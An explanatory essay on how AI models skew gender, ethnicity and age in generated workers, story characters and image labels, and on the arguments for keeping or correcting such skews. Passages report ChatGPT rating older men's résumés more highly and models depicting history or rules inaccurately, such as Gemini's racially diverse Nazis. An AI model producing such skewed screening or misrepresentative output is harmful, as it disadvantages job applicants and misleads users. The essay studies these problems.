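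In 137 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the majority gender among the people the model generated matched that of the real workforce. In the other 27, or 16%, it was reversed. Twenty of these reversals made a mostly male occupation mostly female. For example, women are 23% of US chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs generated by each of the four models. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. It made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce.

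When outputs are this extreme, an average over all occupations is not very informative. The paper describes women as modestly overrepresented on average, but in its pooled regression their share is 6.1 points below their share of the workforce at the median occupation.

On average, the models' share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the official one and their share of Black workers 9 points below, while their share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above and of Asian workers 12 points above. Part of the shortfall of White workers comes from how the categories are counted. In the US statistics a Hispanic person can be of any race, so many workers count as both Hispanic and White, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their workers. Double counting can't explain why Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, or why Asian people's share of Mistral's biologists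 was 87 points above the real one.

The models depicted men's and women's pay as more equal than it really is. In the occupations with enough data, US men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women. Three of the four models gave men and women in the same occupation identical typical salaries.

### Talking animals

There are no official gender statistics for fictional animals, so researchers who study stories have to compare models with human writers. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six language models continue a story in which an animal says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The opening line didn't indicate the animal's gender. The researchers used seven kinds of animal, collected 23,800 stories and recorded the main character's pronouns.

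The two human baselines both come from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), which Walsh had worked on earlier. The first is a count of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books, most of them published since 1950. The second comes from 1,327 people who were asked to continue the river version of the story without being told that it was about gender.

| Source | Female | Male | Neutral, no pronoun or other | Female share of gendered characters |
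|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 31.3% | 66.1% | 2.6% | 32% |
| People's answers | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% | 25% |
| AI stories, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% | 8% |
| AI stories, all settings | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% | 5% |

The books are the less suitable comparison for the neutral column, because avoiding "he" and "she" is easier in three sentences than in a whole book. The last column doesn't have that problem, and in it the models are far more lopsided than either group of humans. Finkley and colleagues say the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character, but that figure compares the models' results across all four settings with a survey that used only the river. For the river stories alone, the difference is nearly fivefold.

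Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality is part of the problem, because a model that mostly avoids gender looks fair even when almost none of its gendered characters are female. The totals fit this argument better than the individual models do. Olmo 3 avoided gender most often, in 85% of its stories, yet 22% of its gendered characters were female, close to the share in the human answers. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often, and under 3% of its gendered characters were female. Mistral's model was the second most neutral and had the worst ratio, with nine female characters in 4,200 stories. Neutral language reduces the number of female characters, but it doesn't seem to determine the ratio of female to male among gendered characters.

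### Inherited from the data or added later

When a model's labels don't match the real workforce, the model may have copied the mismatch from its training data, or its developers may have changed its behaviour afterwards. Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of text, then on examples and ratings of good answers. Some also add hidden instructions or rewrite users' prompts. Each step could create, shrink or reverse a skew.

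Auditors mostly infer the cause from the direction of the error. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute Gemini's female engineers to Google's efforts to make its output more diverse, which is plausible because few people would expect web text to depict engineers as mostly women. This explanation is weaker for chefs, since models from four companies in three countries all reversed the male majority. The training text itself may be the cause. Captions in Stable Diffusion's training data mentioned the gender of mechanics more often when they were women. If writers do the same for chefs, "female chef" could appear in the training text much more often than "male chef", but nobody has tested this.

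Similarities between models are just as hard to interpret. Van der Linden and colleagues take the patterns that all four models share as a sign of common influences such as web text. But companies also use similar methods in later training, which could produce shared patterns too.

Differences between models don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's GPT-4o made 40% of its animal characters male, while its GPT-5.1 made 65% male. Finkley and colleagues think later training probably played a role but can't rule out differences in the data or design. Walsh told UW News, in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), that her team hypothesizes that companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias. She added that with proprietary models "we can only poke at them from the outside".

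Gupta and Brown ran Stable Diffusion, an open model, on their own computer, so no company could have rewritten their prompts, and the absence of social workers must be due to the model itself. Companies could have rewritten the prompts given to the thirteen commercial image models. The Aymara study suggests that rewritten prompts or filtered output may explain Nova Canvas's balance, but balanced training data could have the same effect.

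A direct test would give one model the same prompts before and after its later training and compare both sets of answers with a count of the training data. None of these audits did this. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data and releases the model at several stages of training.

### Which country and which year

Nearly all of these comparisons use the US workforce as the baseline. That is clearly right for van der Linden and colleagues, whose prompt asked for workers in the United States. But the prompts in the image studies named no country, so using an American baseline assumes that "a photo of a teacher" means an American teacher, which a user in another country may not have meant.

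The Aymara study is the only one of these audits that also used global figures. In each group of jobs, the share of men is about three points higher globally than in the US. Measured against the global averages, the models' excess of men in stereotypically male jobs falls from 12 points to 8. Google's Imagen 4 Fast exaggerates the skew by 0.6% relative to the US figures and reduces it by 2% relative to the global ones, but both differences are too small to matter. The global average isn't necessarily the fairer choice, because it doesn't describe any actual country and can hide large differences between countries.

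The year of the workforce figures also matters, because a model's training text may span decades in which the workforce changed. Garg and colleagues warn that their Google News articles come from a range of years, so the 2015 figures aren't an exact match. Their decade-by-decade results suggest that a model trained on text from the 1950s would reflect the workforce of that decade fairly well but that of the 1990s poorly. Studying what a model learned therefore means using workforce figures from the years when people wrote the text. Checking whether its pictures are accurate now requires the latest figures, unless the prompt asks for a scene from the past.

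Even with the country and year settled, some job titles are ambiguous, as "cleaner" was in Gupta and Brown's study. They compared "scientist" with a broad US category that is 48% female, but within it women are roughly 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. Their models drew women in 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists. Those figures are far below 48%, but 18% would be nearly right if a model treated "scientist" as "physicist".

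## Harm done by labels, including accurate ones

A model whose labels matched the workforce perfectly could still do harm. An image tagger might label every nurse and doctor correctly but add the tag "beautiful" only to the women. That tag might be accurate, and nobody would lose a job or a loan because of it, but critics worry that such tags affect how people who read them think of women.

### Two kinds of harm

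*The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach, gave researchers the terms "allocational harm" and "representational harm". As Katzman and colleagues summarise it, an allocational harm unfairly deprives members of a group of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a home or a loan. A representational harm affects what people believe about a group, and so its standing in society. Crawford also explained both in a keynote at a large machine-learning conference that year (Gizmodo, 2017).

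Image taggers are rarely used to decide who gets a job or a loan, so most of the concern about them is over representational harm. It also matters that people read the tags on photos, or hear them through a screen reader if they are blind, whereas an object detector in a car passes its labels to software that steers or brakes. A tagger labels only a few of the many things in a picture, and readers may take the selection as a guide to what is important about the person shown.

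Researchers disagree about whether a single person can suffer a representational harm. Katzman and colleagues say that such a harm affects the standing of a whole group, and so all of its members. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, also include changes in one person's beliefs and feelings. In their example, a loan applicant whom an algorithm rates as a credit risk may think less of themselves even though they get the loan.

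### Four types, and a separate concern

Katzman and colleagues describe four ways a tagger can harm a group's standing. The first is reifying, which means treating a social group as natural and fixed. A classifier that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" is built on the assumption that gender is visible and that there are only two genders. Better accuracy doesn't remove this problem, and Katzman and colleagues list an apparently perfect score as a sign of it, because they think nobody can always tell gender from appearance.

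Stereotyping spreads over-generalised beliefs about a group. An image tagger with gender labels may learn to associate snowboards with men and then tag a female snowboarder "man". A tagger without gender labels can still stereotype through a proxy feature such as hair length, for example by tagging a long-haired doctor "nurse".

A tagger demeans a group when its tags suggest that members deserve less respect. Slurs do this openly, but an ordinary word can do it too, such as "costume" for a religious group's wedding clothes. Sometimes the insult is only in how often a tag is used. A system that applies "beautiful" less often to one ethnic group than to others ranks that group lower, even though leaving the tag off any one photo insults nobody.

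Erasing is the failure to recognise a group or the things that matter to it. A tagger might not apply "person" to people in hijabs, or might have tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah. Katzman and colleagues also imagine a photo of suffragists marching that is tagged "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are accurate, but they leave out that these are women protesting about their treatment as women.

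Taggers also deny people the ability to say for themselves which groups they belong to. A system that tags a stranger "woman" without asking does this even when the tag is accurate. Katzman and colleagues class this as a harm to the individual, but one that can lead to each of the other four harms. For example, a list of tags with no option for non-binary people erases them. A tag can also make someone easier to find, which may expose them to violence, surveillance or the loss of a job. Wang and colleagues count the denial of self-identification as a fifth type of representational harm.

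Some of these labels are wrong, such as "man" for the snowboarder, but the suffragists' tags are accurate, and so is "woman" for a woman who never agreed to the label.

### How taggers described members of Congress

The best-known evidence of a skew in accurate labels comes from *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020). To compare pictures of men and women who differed as little as possible in other ways, the researchers used the official portraits of members of the US Congress who served from 2017 to 2019. The members all had the same job, wore business clothes and faced the camera, mostly in front of a plain background.

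The researchers ran the portraits through Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. They sorted the labels into categories and estimated how many in each category a man and a woman would get, after adjusting for race, age and party. They also checked how often the service detected the people in the portraits and in pictures the politicians had posted on Twitter.

| | Women | Men |
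|---|---|---|
| Labels for physical traits, per portrait | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Labels for occupation, per portrait | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Members detected in their own portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| People detected in the Twitter pictures | 25.8% | 45.3% |

The first two rows show a skew in what the labels describe. The last two show that the service missed women more often than it missed men, which is a literal form of erasure.

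Hair is the clearest example of labels that are accurate but still skewed. The service gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women but hardly any of the men. Schwemmer and colleagues found that 98% of the women had visible hair, compared with 90% of the men, leaving out those who were partly bald. If the service had applied the label to half of the women and half of the men with visible hair, it would have labelled 49% of the women and 45% of the men.

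Under the researchers' standard, which they call "conditional demographic parity," a label should appear equally often for each group among pictures with the same content.

To check whether the labels were correct, the team showed crowd workers 9,250 of the Twitter pictures. Each picture came with some labels the service had assigned with at least 75% confidence and some taken at random from other pictures. The workers usually accepted the service's labels and rejected the random ones. That is good evidence that labels such as "brown hair" were correct, but weaker evidence for occupations, because a worker who sees a woman in a jacket looking into a camera can't know whether she is a television presenter.

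"Television presenter" was the only occupation that the service gave to women more often than to men. Men more often got "spokesperson", "military officer" or "white collar worker". The service also labelled some women "girl", although nobody in the portraits was younger than 34. The hair labels show that accurate labels can be biased, as summaries of the study sometimes say, but the results also include ordinary mistakes.

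Those mistakes can mislead researchers as well as casual readers. About 5% of the pictures that congresswomen tweeted got the label "girl", compared with 1.5% of those from congressmen. Someone might conclude that the women posted more pictures of children, but some of these pictures could have shown the congresswomen themselves.

Amazon's and Microsoft's services had similar skews. Microsoft's was also less accurate and gave labels such as "cake" and "kitchen" to portraits that contained neither. All these results are from 2020 or earlier, and Google has since removed the feature that identified people as men or women. Schwemmer and colleagues warn that each new version of a service needs a new test.

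### Whether skewed pictures change beliefs

The Congress study measured labels but not their effect on people. If representational harm means a change in what people believe about a group, showing it requires testing whether skewed output causes that change. Three teams have tested this with image search, where the skew is in which people appear in the results for a word such as "doctor".

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) first compared Google's image results with the workforce. Women made up 11% of the top 100 pictures for "CEO" but 27% of chief executives in the United States, according to Langston (2015). CEO was an extreme case, but women were only slightly underrepresented across all 45 occupations.

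Kay and colleagues then altered the share of women in some search results and asked people how many women really did each job. The effect was about 7%, but accounts differ on what that means. *Representativeness and face-ism* describes it as a 7% shift in people's perception of the gender split. According to Labroots, the results determined 7% of a participant's later opinion. On the second reading, someone who guessed that 30% of a profession were women and then saw results with 80% women would raise their guess to 33.5% (0.93 × 30 + 0.07 × 80).

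The effect is small on either reading. Labroots quotes Munson as saying that stereotyping in search results does shift people's perceptions, "at least in the short term". Participants also gave higher ratings to search results that matched job stereotypes, so a company that judges its search engine by user satisfaction may have little reason to reduce the skew.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tested people on four jobs that few Americans know, including peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter), because people already have some idea of how many women hold familiar jobs such as chief executive, which limits how far a page of pictures can change their minds. They took the gender ratios for the test from real Google searches for the local word for "person" in 52 countries. About 90% of the results showed men in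 Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more men in their results. The correlation was 0.50, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

In the first experiment, 130 people in the United States guessed whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They guessed again after seeing a page of pictures for that job, showing either 90% or 50% men. They chose "woman" 31% of the time after the mostly male pages and 58% after the balanced ones. Next, they saw photos of a man and a woman and chose which one to hire. The published test statistics imply that they hired the woman about 39% of the time after the mostly male pages and 64% after the balanced ones.

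These effects are much larger than those Kay and colleagues found, but they came from the balanced pages rather than the mostly male ones. Participants had mostly guessed "man" before they saw any pictures, and the mostly male pages left that almost unchanged. A second experiment, with 137 people, is better evidence that a skew can create a belief. It compared pages with 90% men and pages with 70% women, and both moved people's guesses towards the gender they had mostly seen. A third experiment, with 128 people, confirmed the effect on hiring.

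The hiring choices were also unusually easy to influence. Participants knew almost nothing about the job, had only a photo of each candidate and chose right after seeing the pictures. Oddly, those who saw balanced pictures hired women 64% of the time instead of about half. Some participants may have guessed what the study was about. Vlasceanu and Amodio point out that people ordinarily see many such pages, so the effects could add up, but their experiments tested only a single exposure.

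*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. The 423 participants, chosen to represent the US population, each searched Google for descriptions of 22 occupations. One group looked for pictures and another for text in Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

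Ratings in the picture group were on average 0.06 further from zero, in either direction, than those in the text and control groups, which hardly differed from each other. If we read the scale as running from 100% women to 100% men, 0.06 is equivalent to 3 percentage points. The gap was much larger for some occupations. "Model", for example, was rated −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

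This experiment compared pictures with text, not skewed pictures with balanced ones. A text can describe a doctor without mentioning gender, but a photo of a doctor usually shows it, so some of the effect may come simply from seeing men and women at work. A stronger association also isn't always less accurate, since someone who moves "nurse" closer to the female end of the scale may be moving closer to the real makeup of the workforce.

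The team's separate count of Google's pictures makes that less likely as a general explanation. Across 685 occupations, Google's pictures averaged 0.15 on the same scale (about 57.5% men), and the US workforce averaged 0.08 (about 54% men). People who learn from such pictures would, on average, slightly overestimate the share of men in these occupations.

Guilbeault and colleagues also looked for lasting effects with an implicit association test, which timed how quickly people paired words for men and women with words for science and the liberal arts. Participants took it straight after the searches and again three days later. At first, the picture group's bias was 0.11 higher than the control group's on the test's scale, but the gap of 0.05 between the picture and text groups could have been chance. Three days later, only the picture group still differed clearly from the control group.

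The researchers call these results suggestive, because the scores varied between their studies and psychologists dispute the test's reliability. The three-day result is therefore weak evidence that the effect lasts, and it doesn't show that participants' stated beliefs about occupations still differed then.

### Age, where there is little to mirror

People can often defend a skew in gender by pointing to a real difference in the workforce, but a skew in age is harder to defend that way. In a follow-up, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) report that men and women in the US workforce don't differ systematically in age. Yet women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos from five online platforms. In service and production industries, women were older than men in every census year studied, but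 in Google's pictures the men were older.

Accurately labelled pictures can still give a false impression. A photo of a 28-year-old woman labelled "doctor" may be accurate, and so may one of a 50-year-old man, but seeing hundreds of each can mislead people about the ages of female and male doctors.

No census figures give age and gender together for single occupations, so the team had to compare whole industries instead. In pictures of celebrities from the film site IMDb where the true ages were known, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men, but this may partly reflect whom film studios hire.

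In an experiment with 459 people, searching Google for pictures of occupations strengthened participants' association of women with youth, in both their beliefs and their hiring preferences. If an employer acted on such a preference, a representational harm would lead to an allocational one.

A model can also make that step without a human viewer. The same team had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger on average, as Nature Asia (2025) reports, and when asked to judge the résumés, it rated those of older men more highly. Such effects don't always favour men. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a 2026 study of six models in which the average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, because women did worse in some male-dominated jobs and better in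 some female-dominated ones.

### Tracing the harm to a system

In laboratory experiments, researchers can attribute a change in belief to a page of pictures because they decide who sees which page. Outside the laboratory, someone who thinks of doctors as men has also met doctors, watched films and listened to relatives, so it is very hard to say how much of the belief came from one company's tagger.

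Chien and Danks criticise the usual definitions of representational harm because most describe an association between a system's output and an existing inequality without making clear whether the output reflects the inequality or makes it worse. They add that an unfavourable association isn't always wrong. A model that rates less-educated people as worse credit risks may be describing the economy correctly, and governments could use that information to design better policy. If a developer removed the association, some people might get loans without the support they need to repay them.

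A small effect can matter if it reaches many people. Suppose that skewed pictures lower the share of women who apply for a certain kind of job from 10.0% to 9.8%. None of these women would notice, but among a million of them, 2,000 fewer would apply. The harm would also be almost impossible to prove, because an experiment would need roughly 350,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

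Chien and Danks propose measuring psychological changes directly, with questionnaires that psychologists have already tested for measuring things such as distress or social anxiety. They admit that this is hard outside a study. Users would tire of a survey after every conversation with a chatbot, and those who kept answering might not be typical. Researchers would often have to rely on behaviour as indirect evidence of what people think.

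In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate what a system does from what happens as a result. They borrow the distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued that people do things by speaking. If someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?", the words form a question about ability, the act is a request, and the effect is that somebody passes the salt.

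On this account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, and an auditor can look for them in the output without first finding out what any reader believes. Corvi and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other people, and treats the trait they supposedly share as a mark of a genuine member. The trait doesn't have to be a bad one.
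- Demeaning lowers a group by presenting it as different, but without making the trait a test of who belongs.
- Erasing makes a set of groups look simpler or more alike than it is, for example by denying that bisexuality exists.

The definitions address the complaint that representational harm is too vague to measure, because two auditors can check whether a sentence fits a definition even if they disagree about how much damage it does. Effects on people are a separate question, and Corvi and colleagues accept that measuring some of them, such as whether a group withdraws from public debate, probably requires studies of human behaviour over time.

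Katzman and colleagues thought that denying people the chance to identify themselves could lead to stereotyping and the other harms. Corvi and colleagues think this denial is instead a result, since any act that assigns a person to a group can deny them the choice, whether or not it involves a stereotype.

Corvi and colleagues say that a representational harm occurs when an output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, and that this happens the moment the system produces the output. A sceptic could object that this theory settles the question of cause by definition. It implies that a slur nobody reads would already have done harm, and people who want evidence of a change in the world before calling something a harm are unlikely to accept that.

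The theory also doesn't yet cover the skewed labels on the congressional portraits. Corvi and colleagues wrote it for single pieces of text, and they leave pictures and patterns across many outputs to later work. "Brown hair" is true of one congresswoman and isn't a claim about women in general. Any stereotype would lie in the difference between her labels and those of her male colleagues, so an auditor could find it only by comparing many portraits.

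## The arguments for keeping and for correcting a skew

A skew can be accurate and still do harm, so evidence of either one alone doesn't show whether developers should keep or correct it. Both arguments need further premises, which are easier to test when written out.

The argument for keeping a skew goes roughly like this:

1. The skew comes from the training data.
2. The training data reflect the world.
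3. Reporting a real pattern is not an error.
4. Developers should not suppress what is not an error.

Developers should therefore leave the skew alone. If a premise is false for a particular label, the argument fails for that label, though there may be other reasons to keep the skew.

### From the world to the output

Skews come partly from the data. In LAION-400M, the share of women among the people pictured with a word predicted much of the variation in gender skew between words in the models' output. But a model that returns only the most likely label can exaggerate a majority, and developers can add or remove a skew in later training. Anyone who defends a particular label as evidence about the dataset has to rule out both of these causes.

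Whether the data reflect the world depends on which facts about the world they are compared with. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, complete sentences such as "The woman works as a ...". They collected 396,000 completions and compared the most common jobs with US labour statistics.

For most jobs, the share of women in GPT-2's output was close to the real share, and where it differed, it was usually less extreme. It was 8.7 points too high on average in jobs with less than 25% women, and 6.5 points too low in jobs with more than 75% women. But women in GPT-2's output were also concentrated in a few jobs. The five most common, led by waitress and nurse, accounted for 41% of the women, compared with 17% for the top five in the real workforce. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%.

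A model can get the gender split within a job right but the share of each gender in that job wrong. Suppose that a workforce has equal numbers of women and men, and that 4% of the women and 0.5% of the men are nurses. Women are then 89% of nurses. If a model described 12% of the women and 1.5% of the men as nurses, women would still be 89% of nurses, but there would be three times too many nurses. Kirk and colleagues are sure that language models shouldn't exaggerate the segregation of jobs by gender, but they leave open whether a model should reflect the real distribution or correct it.

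GPT-2 also gave 4% of Buddhist men the job of monk. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for this to be true, each of the roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres in the United States would need more than 70 monks. They point out that practising Buddhism is different from being called a Buddhist in a text. The training data may have reflected fairly well how people write about Buddhists, but poorly what Buddhists do for a living.

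### Group statistics and individual people

In the invented hospital, 350 of the 500 women, or 70%, are nurses. A report that gives this figure is accurate, but a tagger that uses it to label every woman a nurse is wrong about the other 150.

The philosopher Jessie Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes the accuracy of a statistic from its projectability, which is whether one can reliably extend it to new cases. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, an article based on an interview with her, gives the example of Dalmatians. A high proportion of Dalmatians in Britain are infertile, but only because people spay them, so the statistic is no reason to think a friend's unspayed Dalmatian can't have puppies. Similarly, one can't reliably extend the link between "first lady" and dark skin in ImageNet to new cases.

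Emerick and Hildebrand, in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, argue that we aren't justified in extending a social pattern to new cases until we can explain why it holds. We can expect the next piece of copper to expand when heated, because physical laws explain why earlier pieces did. If every man in a room so far has been a third son, we have no such reason to expect another, unless something explains the pattern, such as the room belonging to a society for third sons. Social patterns also change quickly, and people react to how others classify them. A label can therefore help produce the pattern that seems to justify it, as when a teacher expects little of her students and they achieve less as a result.

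Group statistics can still be useful. Hear This Idea also warns against refusing to predict any difference between groups, since old people would run more slowly than young people even without social expectations. The share of women among US nurses is a reasonable guide to who will be nursing there next month, but a poor substitute for evidence about the person in the photo.

How poor depends on the other evidence. Suppose that 80% of the hospital's doctors and 20% of its nurses wear a stethoscope in their photos, whatever their gender. The chance that someone is a doctor is then:

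| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| With a stethoscope | 63% (120 of 190) | 90% (280 of 310) |
| Without a stethoscope | 10% (30 of 310) | 37% (70 of 190) |

Once a tagger has taken the stethoscope into account, gender changes the odds of each job but not which job is more likely. A tagger that used the stethoscope alone would label 80% of people correctly, with the same error rate for female and male doctors. Labelling by gender alone would be right for only 70%.

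But if 60% of doctors and 40% of nurses wore stethoscopes, gender would be the better clue. The most accurate tagger would then ignore the stethoscope and call every woman a nurse and every man a doctor. It would be right 70% of the time instead of 60%, but it would mislabel every female doctor. Accuracy and equal treatment conflict in this case, and knowing that the group statistic is true isn't enough to decide which should take priority.

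### Choosing which truths to mention

A label can be accurate about a person and still not be worth applying. A tagger names only a few of the things in a picture, so leaving out "hairstyle" suppresses the truth no more than leaving out "ceiling" does.

Munton suggests that prejudice can lie in which true beliefs come to mind most easily. The parents of an unexceptional child may know her faults but think first of her good qualities. Similarly, someone who thinks mostly of terrorist attacks on hearing the word "Muslim" may believe nothing false about the attacks. The labels on the congressional portraits fit this description, since many were accurate, but the women's labels were more often about looks and the men's more often about work.

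Munton also gives a reason to depart from the real shares that concerns knowledge rather than harm. In *Lost in (Modal) Space* (2023), she argues that fitting our beliefs to the evidence helps us learn how the world is but may make it harder to learn how it could be. She had raised the question earlier, about children's books, in a talk, *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge* (2021). A child whose books contain only male pilots may learn that most pilots are men without learning that women can fly planes. This seems a good reason to include exceptions but a weaker one for equal shares, because a few female pilots may be enough to teach the child that.

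Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who had found that word associations closely match the workforce, also rejected the idea that a system should act on an association because it carries real information. But they were sceptical of deleting the associations. They thought deletion would remove some of the meaning a model had learned, and that the prejudice could return through other words that go along with gender or race. They preferred to keep the associations and compensate with explicit rules about behaviour, much as a person who has absorbed a stereotype can decide not to act on it.

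### The argument for correction

The argument on the other side has three premises:

1. The skew does harm.
2. Correcting the skew would reduce the harm.
3. The correction would cost less than the harm it prevents.

Experiments show that skewed pictures can shift people's beliefs about jobs, slightly for familiar jobs and more for obscure ones. Tracing a lasting harm to one system is very hard, but it is much easier to show that a tagger has wronged a female doctor by calling her a nurse.

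These two harms need different corrections, and a correction for one can worsen the other. Suppose that a tagger labels everyone in the hospital correctly, so that its "nurse" tags go to 350 women and 150 men, and its developer wants equal shares. The developer can remove the tag from x female nurses and add it to y male doctors, which gives:

350 − x = 150 + y, so x + y = 200

Any combination requires wrong tags for 200 people, though a collection of pictures with those tags might weaken the stereotype that nurses are women.

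Critics also say that correction can make a model misrepresent the world. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) mentions the racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini generated. Gemini also suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, for the role of the last emperor of China, and Anthropic's Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. These mistakes are serious, but they are only an argument against correcting everything in the same way.

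A correction can also hide a real inequality. If half the chief executives in generated pictures were women, people might conclude from them that companies had already closed the gap. Wang and colleagues make the related point that gender-blindness and colour-blindness, by ignoring past discrimination, make it easier to attribute today's gaps to innate differences. The image-search experiments measured beliefs about jobs and hiring choices, not whether balanced pictures make people care less about inequality, so they don't show how large this harm is.

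The third complaint is that developers impose a target nobody agreed on. Equal shares for women and men is at least simple to state, but for ethnicity the result depends on which groups the developer lists. With five groups, one of them "Asian", equal shares would make 20% of the people in the pictures Asian. If the developer split that group into East, South and Southeast Asian, there would be seven groups and the Asian share would rise to 43%. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, 2023) finds that value judgements often remain implicit both in technical measures of fairness and in the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice.

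Keeping a skew also means using a target that nobody agreed on, because a developer who changes nothing in effect adopts the make-up of the dataset as the target. For ImageNet, that would mean showing dark skin in about 6% of pictures of people.

### When different treatment is right

Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have too often treated any difference between groups as unfair. A model that treats everyone identically gets the US military draft wrong, because the draft applies to men but not women. It also gets religious exemptions at work wrong. A shop that bans headwear may refuse to let an employee wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

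"Fairness through Difference Awareness" divides tests of fairness into three kinds. Descriptive tests ask about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests ask for value judgements, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as ...", don't specify whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be. Many prompts for pictures, such as "a photo of a doctor", have the same ambiguity.

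Of 37 existing benchmarks for language models, 32 rewarded ignoring differences. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them the right answer picks out one of two groups, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. They calculated two scores:

difference awareness = A ÷ all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + F)

A is the number of questions on which the model correctly picked out a group, and F is the number on which it picked out a group when it should have treated both alike. A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0 for difference awareness, although it would get a perfect score on many older benchmarks. A model that always picks out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

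Two of the ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Prompts instructing a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness. With such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in a job would answer that neither gender was. Prompts encouraging models to notice differences made them draw distinctions where no relevant difference existed.

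The models may have had the necessary knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to identify a difference and judge its importance at the same time. In tests on four benchmarks, ten models did significantly better when asked to identify the relevant differences first and then decide what to do about them than when asked to do both at once.

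These results support correcting some skews and keeping others, but the normative half of the test can't show which ones to correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the answer that Wang and colleagues count as correct for the management analysts. The researchers accept this and let users choose which of the eight sets of questions suit their values.

### Where the two sides part

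Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, examines what people disagree about when they call something biased. Kelly defines an objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, but also allows a neutral sense of the word. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts a biased coin, which departs from the standard set by fair coins but deserves no criticism, with a referee who departs from impartiality. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a neutral sense.

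For skewed labels, the standard for judging bias is the baseline they are compared with. An image generator that draws 87% of nurses as women is biased if the baseline is equal shares of women and men, but not if it is the US nursing workforce. Kelly adds that our views about a subject influence which sources we consider biased about it. But he thinks the norms for judging bias are objective, so he doesn't conclude that the choice of baseline is a matter of taste.

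It also matters whether the standard applies to the process or the outcome, because a biased process can have an unbiased outcome, as Public Discourse (2023) points out in another review of the book. For example, a survey of a single city may happen to represent the whole country. Similarly, the hospital's original tagger came close to the national share of female nurses only because of its mistakes.

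Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, locate the disagreement in what people assume about facts they can't observe. A college may want to admit students with ability and determination, but it sees only test scores and school grades. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions, or worldviews, that can fill the gap:

- "What you see is what you get": for every pair of applicants, |true difference − measured difference| ≤ ε, where ε is a small error.
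- "We're all equal": the distance between any two groups in the true qualities is less than some small ε, so a large gap in the measurements comes from the way society or the test distorts them.

Suppose two groups average 70 and 60 points on a test. If they are equally able, adding 10 points to the second group's scores removes a distortion. If the gap is real, adding those points discriminates against the first group, because its members can then get worse decisions than less able members of the second. The gap may also be partly real, with 4 points of real difference and 6 of distortion. Adding 10 points then overcorrects by 4, while adding none leaves the 6 points of distortion in place.

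*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of arrest records. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, a model trained on the records will overestimate how often that group reoffends. Someone who has only the records can't tell how much of the gap in arrests between groups comes from policing.

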